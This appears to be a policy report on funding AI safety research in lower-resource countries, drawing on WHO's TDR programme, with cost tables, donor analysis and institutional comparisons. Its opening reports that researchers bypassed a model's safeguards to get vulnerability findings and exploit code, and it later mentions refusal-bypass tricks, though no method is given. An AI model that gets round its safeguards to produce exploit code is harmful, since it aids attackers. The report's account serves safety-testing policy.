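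The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could produce the same demonstration, but it still trained a new filter to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic is an interested party, though it also reports that the US government's own testers judged the safeguards extremely strong.

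Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. On 26 June the government approved restoring access for a set of US organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its other partners, both American and foreign, when the controls ended.

The legal basis was doubtful. The essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela but applied it to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether a model's answer counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights or source code. But a researcher in Kampala with six weeks left on a grant could not have waited for an American court to settle these questions.

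The government also intervened with OpenAI, which on 26 June limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the two cases amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June disclaims any licensing requirement. The think tank is critical of the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

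Outsiders still cannot easily find out what the rules are. The executive order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). By October the government had not published the framework that followed. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) says it is unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments. If they may not, Kenya's AI Safety Institute could not test an American model before release, even if the developer wanted it to.

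The Amazon researchers did what safety testers are supposed to do, and as a result everyone lost the model for nearly three weeks. A foreign group that found a similar weakness might hesitate to report it if doing so could end its own project. A programme should agree with developers beforehand on how its grantees report such findings, and should pay grantees for the time they lose if a model becomes unavailable.

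### How far open-weight models fill the gap

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model in the same way, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A university in Accra that has downloaded a model can keep studying it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. It can also repeat an experiment on the same version years later, which is often impossible with a commercial chatbot.

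The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, which is close enough for many purposes. Researchers can use them to study how refusals work inside a model, why safeguards weaken in some languages, or whether a new filter survives attempts to remove it. Researchers get full white-box access to these models, which outside testers of closed models almost never get. Open-weight models are also reasonable to study because a hospital or start-up with little money may well choose one.

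Open models are poor substitutes for closed ones in research meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities, because an ability that first appears in a closed model may take months to reach an open one. They are also poor substitutes when the findings are meant to apply to a closed model, because results may not carry over. If an open Chinese model gives bad medical advice in Twi, that is weak evidence about ChatGPT, which went through different training and has different safeguards. A researcher could repeat the black-box part of the study on the closed model to see whether the behaviour matches, but she could not check whether it has the same cause.

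Model size is another obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load, while a model with eight billion parameters fits on one good graphics card. Many groups in lower-resource countries will therefore study small models, and some of their findings may not hold for large ones.

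### Where the computing power is

According to the UN panel's figures, the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and all other countries, including Japan and all of Europe, share the rest. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that delegates at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 warned that advanced computing was concentrating in rich economies. The panel's figures leave out smaller machines, which matter because much safety research needs far less computing power than a supercomputer provides.

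AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At launch, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens that a user sent and $50 per million that the model wrote, according to eWeek. The table uses those prices to estimate the cost of the first two experiments and assumes $3 an hour to rent a chip for the third.

| Invented experiment | Size | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
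| Medical questions in six languages | 1,000 questions, five times per language; 200 tokens in and 500 out each time | $810 |
| AI agents doing office tasks | 100 tasks, ten runs each; 2 million tokens in and 25,000 out per run | $21,250 |
| Retraining and examining an open-weight model | Eight chips for two weeks | $8,064 |

The agents cost so much because agents typically reread their earlier work at every step. Developers often discount repeated text, and a cheaper model would also reduce the bill.

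Most of the cost of the language test would be paying people. Translating 1,000 questions of 20 words each into five languages, at ten cents a word, would cost $10,000. Having native speakers check a tenth of the 30,000 answers, at three minutes each and $15 an hour, would add $2,250. Computing would then be about 6% of the total. A shortage of chips is therefore a weak reason not to test chatbots in Hausa, though it is a real barrier to research on agents or the internal workings of large models.

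### Shared pools of chips

Participants at the Bridgetown summit wanted countries in each region to share a pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, so that every country would have at least some computing power. Governments, companies and charitable funders would set up the pools together. Xinhua's account of the proposal gives no size, budget or starting date.

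Some pools already exist on a national or smaller scale. India's government subsidises GPU time for researchers and start-ups under its national AI programme, and Lavinda's list includes a US national scheme and one for Connecticut. In October 2026, UNDP and the GSMA, the mobile phone operators' trade body, signed a partnership for Africa that makes access to computing a priority (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI*). UNDP's involvement is encouraging for anyone who wants it to host a programme modelled on TDR.

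At $3 per chip-hour, a pool of 100 chips running all year would cost about $2.6 million. If researchers kept the chips busy 60% of the time, the pool could support about 195 experiments like the third one in the table. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a far larger undertaking, in which countries other than the United States and China would combine their computing power and train their own frontier models.

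Start-ups and ministries would also want to use the chips in a pool, and one company training a commercial model could fill the queue for weeks, so a share would have to be reserved for safety research. The chips would be useless for testing Fable 5 or ChatGPT, which run only on computers that their developers use or approve. A programme should therefore divide its computing budget between chips for open-weight models and credits for closed ones, and let grantees move money between the two.

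### Research groups and fellowships

The best-documented scheme is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme in Cape Town that first ran from January to April 2026. Its subjects include the safety of interactions among many AI systems and the gradual loss of human influence. AI Safety South Africa runs it with the University of Cape Town and two research organisations, and the mentors work at places such as MIT, Oxford and Google DeepMind. According to Manifund, over 1,000 people applied, but only six places had funding.

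Each Cape Town fellow's place cost about $20,500, of which 46% went to the stipend and 2% to computing. The computing share was about $410 per fellow, enough for half of the language test in the table or 19 runs of the agent test. According to the grant-listing site Granted, Anthropic's safety fellowship spends roughly $60,000 per fellow on computing over four months, which would pay for about 2,800 agent runs. Cape Town fellows may also have used their mentors' computers, but the gap is so large that it must affect which questions they can take on.

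The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave the fellowship $30,000, and the Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 on condition that others gave $35,000, though the organisers expected it to drop this condition. AI Safety South Africa also had $117,000 from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, for its general costs and $134,000 from the UK's AI Security Institute for research on evaluation. None of these funders is African. The fellows produced research posters, and the organisers called the programme a great success. It will take some years to learn how many fellows stay in safety research.

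Elsewhere the groups are small or focus on policy. The ILINA Program in Kenya trains African researchers and is a partner in the Cape Town organisers' plans. In India, Digital Futures Lab studies how AI affects society. Southeast Asia has a well-equipped government institute, but it is in Singapore, a rich country.

Governments have also begun to link institutions through a UN-linked network for building AI capacity. By February 2026, 14 countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Senegal and Vietnam, had nominated institutions to it, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. Nominating an institution requires very little of a government, and the network covers AI in general, so the list does not show how many institutions work on AI safety.

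These numbers are tiny compared with the field as a whole. If 1,000 people worldwide work full time on AI safety, which is probably too low by now, they do 1,000 person-years of work a year. Fifteen fellows working for three months do less than four, or under 0.4% of that total. The Cape Town fellowship also recruits worldwide, partly to help researchers who cannot easily get visas for Britain or the United States, so not all of its work builds African capacity.

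Even so, 1,000 applications for six funded places suggest that a lack of interest is not holding the field back. A shortage of supervisors may be a bigger constraint. The Cape Town programme relied on mentors from abroad, as TDR did in its early years, and fellows who want to continue after April need someone nearby to work for. The organisers say that three South African universities have a growing demand for safety researchers. Paying the salaries of a few senior people at those universities might help the field more than funding another round of fellowships.

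### Losing people to AI companies

There is little direct evidence on how many safety researchers leave lower-resource countries for AI companies. The export-control order showed that Anthropic employs foreign nationals, but not how many or where they come from. The *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure does not separate people who left home from those who stayed, or lower-resource countries from rich ones such as France. The paper's suggestion that countries outside the United States and China could "call home" leading researchers implies that many have left.

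The same pull may be visible on a small scale at AI Safety South Africa. Its director had helped at least ten people make major career moves towards AI safety, according to Manifund. They include an engineer at BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with roots in London, and a fellow of MATS, a research programme based in California. These moves are successes for the field, and both people may still live in South Africa, but neither position is at a South African institution.

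Higher pay helps draw researchers to AI developers. The Cape Town stipend is about $725 a week, plus meals and accommodation. Anthropic's fellowship pays fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, according to Granted, roughly four times as much at recent exchange rates. The cost of living is higher in London than in Cape Town, but less than four times as high. Permanent jobs at developers usually pay even more than the fellowship.

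A joint programme could not match those salaries for many people, and it should probably not try. It could pay a researcher in Nairobi enough to support a family, and employ her for five years rather than three months so that she would not have to keep reapplying for her job. It could also let her choose her own research questions, which a company is less likely to do. Some people would still leave. A Ghanaian engineer at OpenAI who insists on testing in Twi might do more for Ghana than she could from Accra, but a programme can't rely on that happening.

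### Does the UN panel's advice apply to safety research?

In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that poorer countries might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Its November brief on AI capacity was more hopeful. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and should choose based on the problem, their resources and national priorities. The panel thought that countries could adapt language models for modest sums by using open models, rented computing and carefully chosen local data. It also found that data has the highest reuse value of any investment but currently receives the least.

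This is good advice for building useful AI. A farming ministry that wants to identify crop diseases from photographs doesn't need Fable 5. A small model trained on local photographs may be cheaper and work better. Such specialised systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture, according to the summary by the UN Innovation Network.

Safety researchers have less freedom to choose their technology, because they need to test the systems people use. If patients in Kumasi ask ChatGPT about their pills, a researcher has to test ChatGPT, even if a small open model would be more convenient to study. Similarly, a doctor facing an outbreak of sleeping sickness cannot choose to study a different parasite because it grows better in the laboratory.

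The panel's advice therefore holds for only some safety research. It fits research on the harms of local use well. Tests written by native speakers are a form of local data, can be reused on each new model, and need only black-box access. The advice also fits work on safeguards for open-weight models. Researchers can study how open models work inside using rented chips, although the results may not apply to closed models. The advice does not fit early warning about the most capable models, which depends on access before release that local data and training cannot replace. According to Xinhua's summary, the brief calls for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during their use. At present, developers decide who checks those guardrails.

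Governments have some power to bargain for access to models. According to allAfrica, French President Emmanuel Macron argued at Bridgetown that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. Giving testers access to models could be a similar condition. For example, twenty countries that bought AI services together might get a week to test a new model before their ministries adopted it. A joint programme could supply the testers and negotiate one agreement for all its grantees. The agreement should let grantees publish unfavourable results and require the company to keep the tested version available long enough for others to repeat the work.

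Such an agreement would bind the developer but not the US government, so it could not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June. Every grant for work on a closed model should therefore also name an already downloaded open-weight model that the researcher could use to continue the work.

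## Funding, independence from funders and speed

A handful of donors, mostly governments spending their foreign-aid budgets, decide how much TDR can do. A joint AI safety programme would have more donors to approach, because AI has made some people and companies very rich, but many of them have a financial interest in what the research finds.

### Who pays for TDR

TDR's voluntary contributions came to $11.2 million in 2024, down from $12.2 million in 2023, according to WHO's *Voluntary contributions by fund and by contributor, 2024* (2025). Governments gave 82% of the 2024 total.

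| Contributor in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | $2.04 million | 18% |
| Sweden | $1.98 million | 18% |
| United States | $1.77 million | 16% |
| Luxembourg | $1.60 million | 14% |
| Gates Foundation | $1.54 million | 14% |
| Belgium | $0.68 million | 6% |
| UNDP | $0.48 million | 4% |
| Germany | $0.43 million | 4% |
| Everyone else | $0.69 million | 6% |

One year's figures can mislead because WHO may record a multi-year grant in a single year. This may be why the United Kingdom, which chairs TDR's board, is not on the 2024 list. The list also excludes any money from WHO's own budget. Still, five donors supplied about 80% of the contributions, while India, Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico together gave about $131,000.

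Votes on the board aren't closely tied to how much each funder gives. Mexico gave $10,000 and holds one of the contributors' 12 seats, while the Gates Foundation gave $1.5 million and has no seat.

Donors can still shape the agenda by tying their money to specific projects. According to the Graduate Institute (2018), a university in Geneva, governments and international institutions pay into TDR's core budget, which the board can spend as it decides, while the US aid agency USAID and the Gates Foundation have paid for specific projects. The company fellowship, for example, stayed tiny until the Gates Foundation became its main funder. A donor's interest therefore decided which kind of training grew, though the fellowship may well have deserved the money.

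Until about 2000, TDR reserved up to a third of its resources for capacity strengthening, which shielded that work from such pressure. The stagnation that Daar and colleagues found came a few years later.

### How TDR nearly collapsed

From 1999, large new funders put money into the product development partnerships that TDR had helped to start. Carucci and Gottlieb (2008), in *The Future of TDR*, call the growth in funding from outside TDR unprecedented. They report that the external reviewers concluded TDR had not become a credible partner for other leading funders and risked becoming marginal. Mbewu (2008), in a comment with the same title, was more optimistic. He ran South Africa's Medical Research Council, which had worked with TDR on tuberculosis trials, but he too wrote that TDR now shared its field with many other agencies.

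TDR then grew quickly. Reeder (2014), writing as its director, calls the programme "a victim of its own success". Its record attracted many requests for help, so it took on more development projects and large clinical trials and hired many more staff in Geneva. Ridley and colleagues reported only two significant drug projects in 2008, so much of this expansion probably came later or consisted of trials of existing drugs.

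TDR's plans assumed that income would keep rising, but it did not after the global financial crisis. Reeder calls the shortfall very large but gives no figure. TDR cut its staff dramatically and gave priority to trials that had already recruited patients, because it had ethical obligations to those patients. Other projects lost their support early, and some investigators found money elsewhere while others had to give up. TDR won the Gates Award for Global Health during this period, in 2011. The medical journal The Lancet ran a piece headlined "a time to live or die?" about the programme the next year.

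TDR survived by shrinking, leaving most drug development to other organisations and making hardly any training grants for three years. Its earlier work still produced results, with 207 papers published in 2012 acknowledging TDR's support, 65% of which had a first author from a disease-endemic country. Reeder, who led the recovery and had reason to describe it favourably, admits that the abandoned projects hurt TDR's reputation.

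In a funding crisis, an AI programme would need to protect students halfway through a degree and researchers who had turned down a company's offer because they expected five years of salary, but it would rarely have patients to protect.

### Planning for less money

TDR has since planned for more than one level of income. For 2018–19, its board approved both a $40 million and a $50 million budget, and TDR was to follow whichever its income allowed. The two-year budget for 2024–25 was $50 million, and in 2024 the board approved the same amount for 2026–27, according to WHO. That is $25 million a year, more than twice what donors contributed in 2024. To spend the full 2024–25 budget, TDR would have needed savings, money from WHO or much higher contributions in 2025. On its *About us* page, TDR introduces its latest financial report with the words "a period of uncertain funding".

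WHO is in worse financial trouble. It had to cut its proposed 2026–27 budget for its main programmes from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, partly because the United States withdrew (WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Programme Budget 2026–2027* (2025)). At one point in 2025 it had secured only $2.6 billion, according to GHTC's *WHO in transition*. TDR belongs to a separate part of WHO's budget for programmes that have their own governing bodies, so it does not automatically share the cut. But it runs small grants with WHO's African office, whose budget fell by 14%. The United States also provided 16% of the money TDR received in 2024. Without that contribution, TDR would have received $9.4 million.

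TDR's other supporters are also short of money. WHO expected donor funding for global health to be 40% lower in 2025 than in 2023 (Devex's *How the Stop TB board plans to future-proof tuberculosis finance*). UNICEF (2025), one of the co-sponsors, planned to spend 22% less through its country programmes in 2026–29. The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, a research centre in the same field, lost 6% of its revenue in 2025, largely because of cuts in international health funding (Swiss TPH's *Advancing global health in challenging times*).

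Having several donors protected TDR from the loss of any one of them, but it gives little protection when aid budgets fall together. AI philanthropy has a similar weakness, since much of the money comes from people whose wealth depends on technology shares, and a market crash could hit all of them at once. A programme funded by both aid donors and AI philanthropists would probably have a steadier income than one that relied on only one group.

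### New funds for AI in developing countries

In February 2026 António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he said the fund would build "basic capacity in developing countries" and pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and inclusive ecosystems. He discussed safety elsewhere in the speech but did not list safety research among the fund's purposes.

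The target would pay for TDR at $25 million a year for 120 years. It is not far below the UN's regular budget for 2026, which was $3.45 billion after deep cuts (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). No government seems to have announced a pledge, and Guterres was still proposing a fund at Bridgetown nine months later. The fund's main advocate is about to leave office and aid budgets are shrinking, so it will probably start far below its target, if it starts at all.

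The African Development Bank and UNDP have a more developed plan, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which they launched in February 2026. By October they were preparing to start in five countries and reach 20 by the end of 2027. UNDP (2026) says the initiative aims to mobilise $1 billion a year for a decade, much of it from governments and private investors. It is meant to raise productivity and create jobs. The expected results include spoken advice for farmers in their own languages and software that helps clinics decide on treatment.

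Somebody ought to test that software before nurses rely on it. One per cent of the initiative's yearly target would be $10 million, and one per cent of the Global Fund's would be $30 million. Asking for a small fixed share of either to pay for testing may be easier than persuading governments to set up a third fund. The testers would also know in advance which systems clinics and farmers were going to use.

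### When AI companies pay for safety research

A group that depends on a developer's money has reason to avoid embarrassing that developer, even if the developer asks for nothing. A researcher who hopes for another grant may test only for faults that the developer already admits. Even readers who checked her experiments would not know about the ones she decided against running.

Foundations that own shares in a developer have much the same conflict. If a foundation owned $50 billion of a company's shares and gave a testing group $5 million a year, a damaging report that lowered the share price by 0.1% would cost the foundation $50 million, equal to ten years of its grants to the group. The people who run the foundation may be honest, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

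There is still a case for taking money from AI developers and their investors. They create much of the need for testing, so it seems fair for them to pay for some of it. They can also decide faster than governments, and a programme that refused their money might be unable to hire good applicants. Governments have interests too. French officials, for example, would dislike a report that the models of Mistral, a French company, did badly in Swahili.

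Pooled core funding would make researchers somewhat more independent of funders. Donors would pay into one account, the board would divide it up, and researchers would not know whose money had paid for their grants. TDR's core budget works roughly like this. But pooling would not make the programme itself any less dependent on its donors. If one company supplied 40% of the pool, everyone in the programme would know how much money they would lose if it left.

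Limiting each donor's share deals with that problem more directly, but the limit has to suit the number of donors. A 15% limit would have forced TDR to turn away about $2.1 million in 2024, nearly a fifth of its contributions. Refusing money from Switzerland, Sweden and the United States would have reduced the total enough to put Luxembourg and the Gates Foundation over 15% as well. A 20% limit would have cost TDR nothing. For an AI programme, a combined limit on all AI developers and donors with a large stake in one would be more useful than a limit on individual governments such as Sweden. If that limit were 20% of a $25 million budget, they could give $5 million in total, and the programme could survive if all of them left.

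A levy would stop a company from punishing the programme by leaving. WHO already has something close to a levy for influenza. Manufacturers that use its system for sharing flu viruses pay a yearly contribution, and the scheme's proposed budget for 2026–27 is $46.8 million. WHO's 2024 list shows that five Japanese and Chinese vaccine makers each paid exactly $298,507, which suggests that a formula sets the amount.

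The sums would be trivial for large AI companies. Guterres described $3 billion as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, so $25 million would be less than 0.01%. Making the companies pay would be difficult because they need nothing from a safety programme comparable to the viruses that vaccine makers need, and the US government would probably oppose an international charge on American companies. Lower-resource countries could add a 1% fee to their own contracts for AI services, but they would have to buy $2.5 billion of services a year to raise $25 million.

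A programme could therefore start with pooled money and a limit on the combined contributions of AI-linked donors, then add a fee on contracts if enough governments agreed. It would also need strict rules for its board. TDR asked members to complete a conflict-of-interest form before their June 2026 meeting and scheduled separate informal meetings for contributors and for endemic countries (TDR (2026)). An AI board should publish such forms and have members declare any shares they own in AI companies.

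### What $25 million a year would buy

The budget below is based on the costs of existing programmes. A year-long fellowship is priced at four times the cost of a three-month place in Manifund's appeal. The figure for a research group is the sum of two grants to AI Safety South Africa, from Open Philanthropy and the UK's AI Security Institute. It assumes that together they covered one year, though the actual period may have been longer or shorter. The computing allowance is what Anthropic's fellowship spends on each fellow in four months, according to Granted. The administration share comes from TDR's *Programme Budget and Workplan 2020-2021*, which allocated 83% of a $50 million two-year budget to operations.

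| Item | Unit cost | With TDR's planned budget | With TDR's 2024 contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long fellowships | $82,000 | 75 for $6.15 million | 32 for $2.62 million |
| Research groups | $251,000 a year | 40 for $10.04 million | 18 for $4.52 million |
| Computing allowances | $60,000 a project | 76 for $4.56 million | 36 for $2.16 million |
| Administration | 17% of the total | $4.25 million | $1.91 million |
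| Total | | $25.00 million | $11.21 million |

TDR counts staff who work directly on its projects as operations spending, so an AI programme that hired its own scientists would have less for grants than the table suggests. Even so, 75 one-year fellowships would provide 50 times as much research time as the six funded places in Cape Town. At first there would be too few supervisors for 75 fellows, so a new programme should begin with fewer fellows and more salaries for senior researchers.

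The two columns also show how TDR got into trouble. A programme that promised 40 groups five years of support and then received only $11.21 million a year would have to drop 22 of them. It could avoid this by signing each five-year grant only when it already had all the money for that grant. Supporting one group for five years costs $1.255 million, so $10.04 million a year would start eight groups a year. The programme would reach 40 groups in its fifth year, and if its income then collapsed, every group could finish its term. The drawback is a slow start, which matters a good deal in AI.

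### Ten doublings in one grant

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

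At that rate, horizons would double ten times during a three-year grant, growing by a factor of about 1,000. A horizon of 27 hours would become roughly 14 years of full-time work. That figure is too uncertain to plan around, because the trend may change and METR's tasks are not a fair sample of all research. But even if horizons doubled only once a year, 27 hours would become 216 in three years, which is more than five weeks of full-time work.

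TDR works on a much longer timescale. According to TDR, its current company fellowship takes three years from selection to the research project at home. TDR and its partners worked for two decades on moxidectin, which US regulators approved in 2018 as the first new treatment for river blindness in 20 years. The malaria centre in Bamako also took more than ten years to grow. TDR's board meets once a year, and an AI time horizon would grow about tenfold between meetings.

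TDR took nearly four years to become fully operational, which would be about 12 doublings. In *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, Harris and Deb (2024) argue that foundations should pay for a temporary body at once, because governments might need years or even decades to agree on a permanent one. They were writing about AI regulation, not safety research, and Deb worked for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he was recommending a larger role for funders like his own. But their idea would suit a research programme too. Foundations could pay for the first two years while governments negotiated. The founding agreement would have to set a date from which the limits on donors applied, because otherwise the first donor might still be choosing the projects ten years later.

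### Which skills and institutions keep their value

Some of what an AI safety researcher learns goes out of date within months. A trick that gets round one model's refusals may stop working when the developer retrains that model. Programming skill is also losing value, since METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A student who starts a three-year PhD to learn to write test software well may find by graduation that an AI agent does it better and more cheaply.

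Other skills should last longer. A nurse in Kumasi will still know how her patients describe an overdose, and someone trained in statistics will still notice that 75 questions are too few. Knowing how to design an experiment that could prove its author wrong is useful with any model. AI may eventually do these things well too, but someone with the same knowledge would have to check that it did.

Institutions may keep their value longer than skills do. A hospital's agreement to share chatbot conversations can take a year to negotiate but can then serve many studies. A record of incidents becomes more useful as it grows, because researchers can check whether a new model repeats an old mistake. Dissou Affolabi, who manages Benin's tuberculosis programme, said that after eight years of work with TDR his team felt "more in control and bolder in doing research". TDR chose that quotation for its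 own strategy document, but such confidence plausibly takes years to build and outlasts any one project.

An AI programme should therefore give researchers long contracts but keep their projects short. A researcher with five years of salary could choose a new question every six months, a period of less than two doublings. The programme could allocate computing credits yearly, since prices and models change. The board could set the budget and priorities at its annual meeting. It could let a small committee decide within two weeks to approve grants of up to $15,000, the size of TDR's small grants in Africa.

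### Small teams with AI agents

AI agents could make a small team much more productive, at least in the work that agents do well. Suppose three people in Kumasi need 100 days to test a medical chatbot. They spend 60 days writing software, running the test and analysing the results, and 40 days checking answers with nurses. If agents cut the 60 days to six, the test takes 46 days and the team can run more than twice as many tests a year. Even if agents cut the 60 days to nothing, the test still takes 40 days, so the team can run at most two and a half times as many.

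Checking answers would then be the slowest part, and a team in Kumasi has an advantage over one in London in doing it. Better agents could therefore make local knowledge more valuable, though a London team with the same agents and a few paid reviewers in Ghana might do nearly as well.

The advantage would shrink if AI could also check the answers. The AI grader in the 2025 language test was not good enough, but current models may be much better. To find out, native speakers would have to mark a sample of answers for each new grader and compare their marks with the AI's. Marking only a sample might take four days instead of 40, and the team could then run far more tests with the same nurses. But a programme that had trained 50 people only to mark answers would have more markers than it needed.

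Agents also create a new form of dependence on developers. The company that provides an agent can raise its price or withdraw it, and if a team uses the agent to test the same company's model, the agent may share the model's blind spots. A team can reduce these risks by rerunning part of the analysis with an open-weight model from another developer. It should also keep at least one person who can read the agent's code and find mistakes in it, which is a good reason to continue teaching some programming.

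## Other ways to organise the same work

The table compares TDR with five other bodies that pay for research poorer countries need. It covers who decides what to fund, who holds the money, where the research happens and how long applicants wait for a grant.

| Body | Who decides | Who holds the money | Where the research happens | How fast a grant is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDR | A board of governments, agencies and research organisations | WHO | Mostly countries with the diseases | Expert committees long met only once or twice a year |
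| European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership (EDCTP), for medical trials | The European Commission and an association of European and African countries | An EU body in Brussels | Sub-Saharan Africa, with European partners | Up to eight months after the deadline |
| CGIAR, for farming research | A council of funders and developing countries, and each centre's own board | A trust fund at the World Bank, and the centres | Permanent centres, mostly in developing countries | Centre staff need no grant to start work |
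| AI4D, for responsible AI | Canada's development research agency, with the UK government | The Canadian agency | Universities and institutes, mainly in Africa | Under five months from call to planned start, in one 2025 call |
| International network of government AI institutes | Its ten members | Each member | Each member's own institute | Makes no grants |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Its partner organisations | Each partner | The partners' own countries | Has announced no grants |

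### Older models from medicine and farming

EDCTP, which helped to pay for TDR's company fellowship, requires every project to include both European and African partners. It began in 2003 as a European economic interest grouping, a simple legal form for cross-border cooperation. Evaluators of this first phase found that African partners had too small a role in running the programme and that a few countries hosted much of the work. An association that both African and European countries could join as full members took over for the second phase in 2014. Since 2021 the programme has been a joint undertaking, an EU body with its own budget. The European Commission and the association, which has more than 45 member countries, each hold half the votes on its board.

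African governments have real power in EDCTP, but they share half of the vote with European governments and cannot pass anything that Europe opposes. In return they get a programme whose expected yearly funding is at least six times what TDR plans to spend. The expected budget for the third phase, which runs from 2021 to 2031, is about €1.84 billion, with €890 million from the EU, €550 million from the association's member states and up to €400 million from others. Over its three phases EDCTP has supported more than 600 clinical studies, including trials of two new oral treatments for sleeping sickness.

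EU procedures are slow, however. The EU's research rules allow eight months between the application deadline and a signed grant, and the joint undertaking needed two years to gain full control of its finances. EDCTP has issued special calls for proposals in emergencies, for Ebola in 2018 and COVID-19 in 2020, and an AI programme could do the same after a serious incident.

One advantage of a European and African programme for AI safety would be that the EU's AI law lets regulators demand access to general-purpose models on the European market, which no aid agency can do. However, the regulators might not share that access with researchers in Kampala.

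Since 1971, donors to CGIAR, originally the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, have supported permanent research centres in countries such as Mexico, Nigeria, India and the Philippines. TDR's planners decided against this approach when they dropped the institute in Ndola. In 1966 the rice institute in the Philippines, which is older than CGIAR, released IR8, a short-stemmed rice that yielded far more than older varieties when farmers could give it water and fertiliser.

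Permanent centres can maintain collections for longer than a three-year grant lasts. CGIAR's centres keep hundreds of thousands of seed samples, which breeders can go back to decades later. An AI centre could store secret test questions, records of incidents and copies of old open-weight models. Its staff could also start testing a new model on the day it came out.

But a centre costs about the same every year, whether or not its work is still useful. It is also hard to merge or close. Since 2019 CGIAR's funders have pressed its centres to act as one organisation, and several centres have resisted giving up their independence.

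Location also matters differently for AI research than for crop research. A rice breeder can serve a whole climate zone from one set of fields, but an AI centre in Nairobi would be no better than one in London at judging answers in Twi and would still need partners in Ghana.

### Canada's funder and its British money

The International Development Research Centre (IDRC) is a public corporation that Canada's parliament created in 1970. In 2020 it started Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) in Africa with Sweden's aid agency. The first phase cost CAD20 million over five years. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* lists what it paid for: three policy research hubs, three AI laboratories at public universities, and nearly 100 locally led innovations. These counts do not show how many of the innovations are still in use.

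In 2024 the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) joined IDRC for a second, much larger phase. An expansion into Asia and the Pacific added CAD34.7 million from the UK and CAD6.9 million from IDRC, bringing the total to CAD100 million, according to IDRC. Over five years that is about US$14 million a year, more than donors gave TDR in 2024.

The UK is paying £53 million (83%) of AI4D's £63.6 million budget, according to FCDO's *Annual Review* (2025), although AI4D looks like a Canadian programme. The review gave AI4D an A+ after its first year, but FCDO was assessing a programme it funds. Two months earlier, the British government had announced it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Without the British share, AI4D would have had only £10.6 million over five years.

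IDRC can make grants fairly quickly. Its *Call for concept notes* (2025), on how AI affects African economies, opened on 7 August 2025 and closed six weeks later. IDRC expected the chosen projects to begin on 1 January 2026, according to Memorial University in Canada, which circulated the call. The call offered up to four grants, each of up to CAD1 million over three years. A full grant, at about US$240,000 a year, would roughly cover a research group the size of AI Safety South Africa. AI4D also makes much smaller awards, such as the one in IDRC's *AI and digital governance*, which was CAD134,000 for one year of work.

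AI4D has also begun to work on safety. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* introduces the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town. It is the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to focus on policy and governance. The hub is meant to bring African priorities into global debates on AI safety, which is useful but different from testing models.

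A separate alliance, with more than CAD5 million, will study which AI tools work in poorer countries and who benefits from them. One of its four funders is Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and that could be awkward when the alliance judges a Google product.

### Two AI networks without grants

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members. Kenya is the only lower-resource country among them, and the others are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South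 Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

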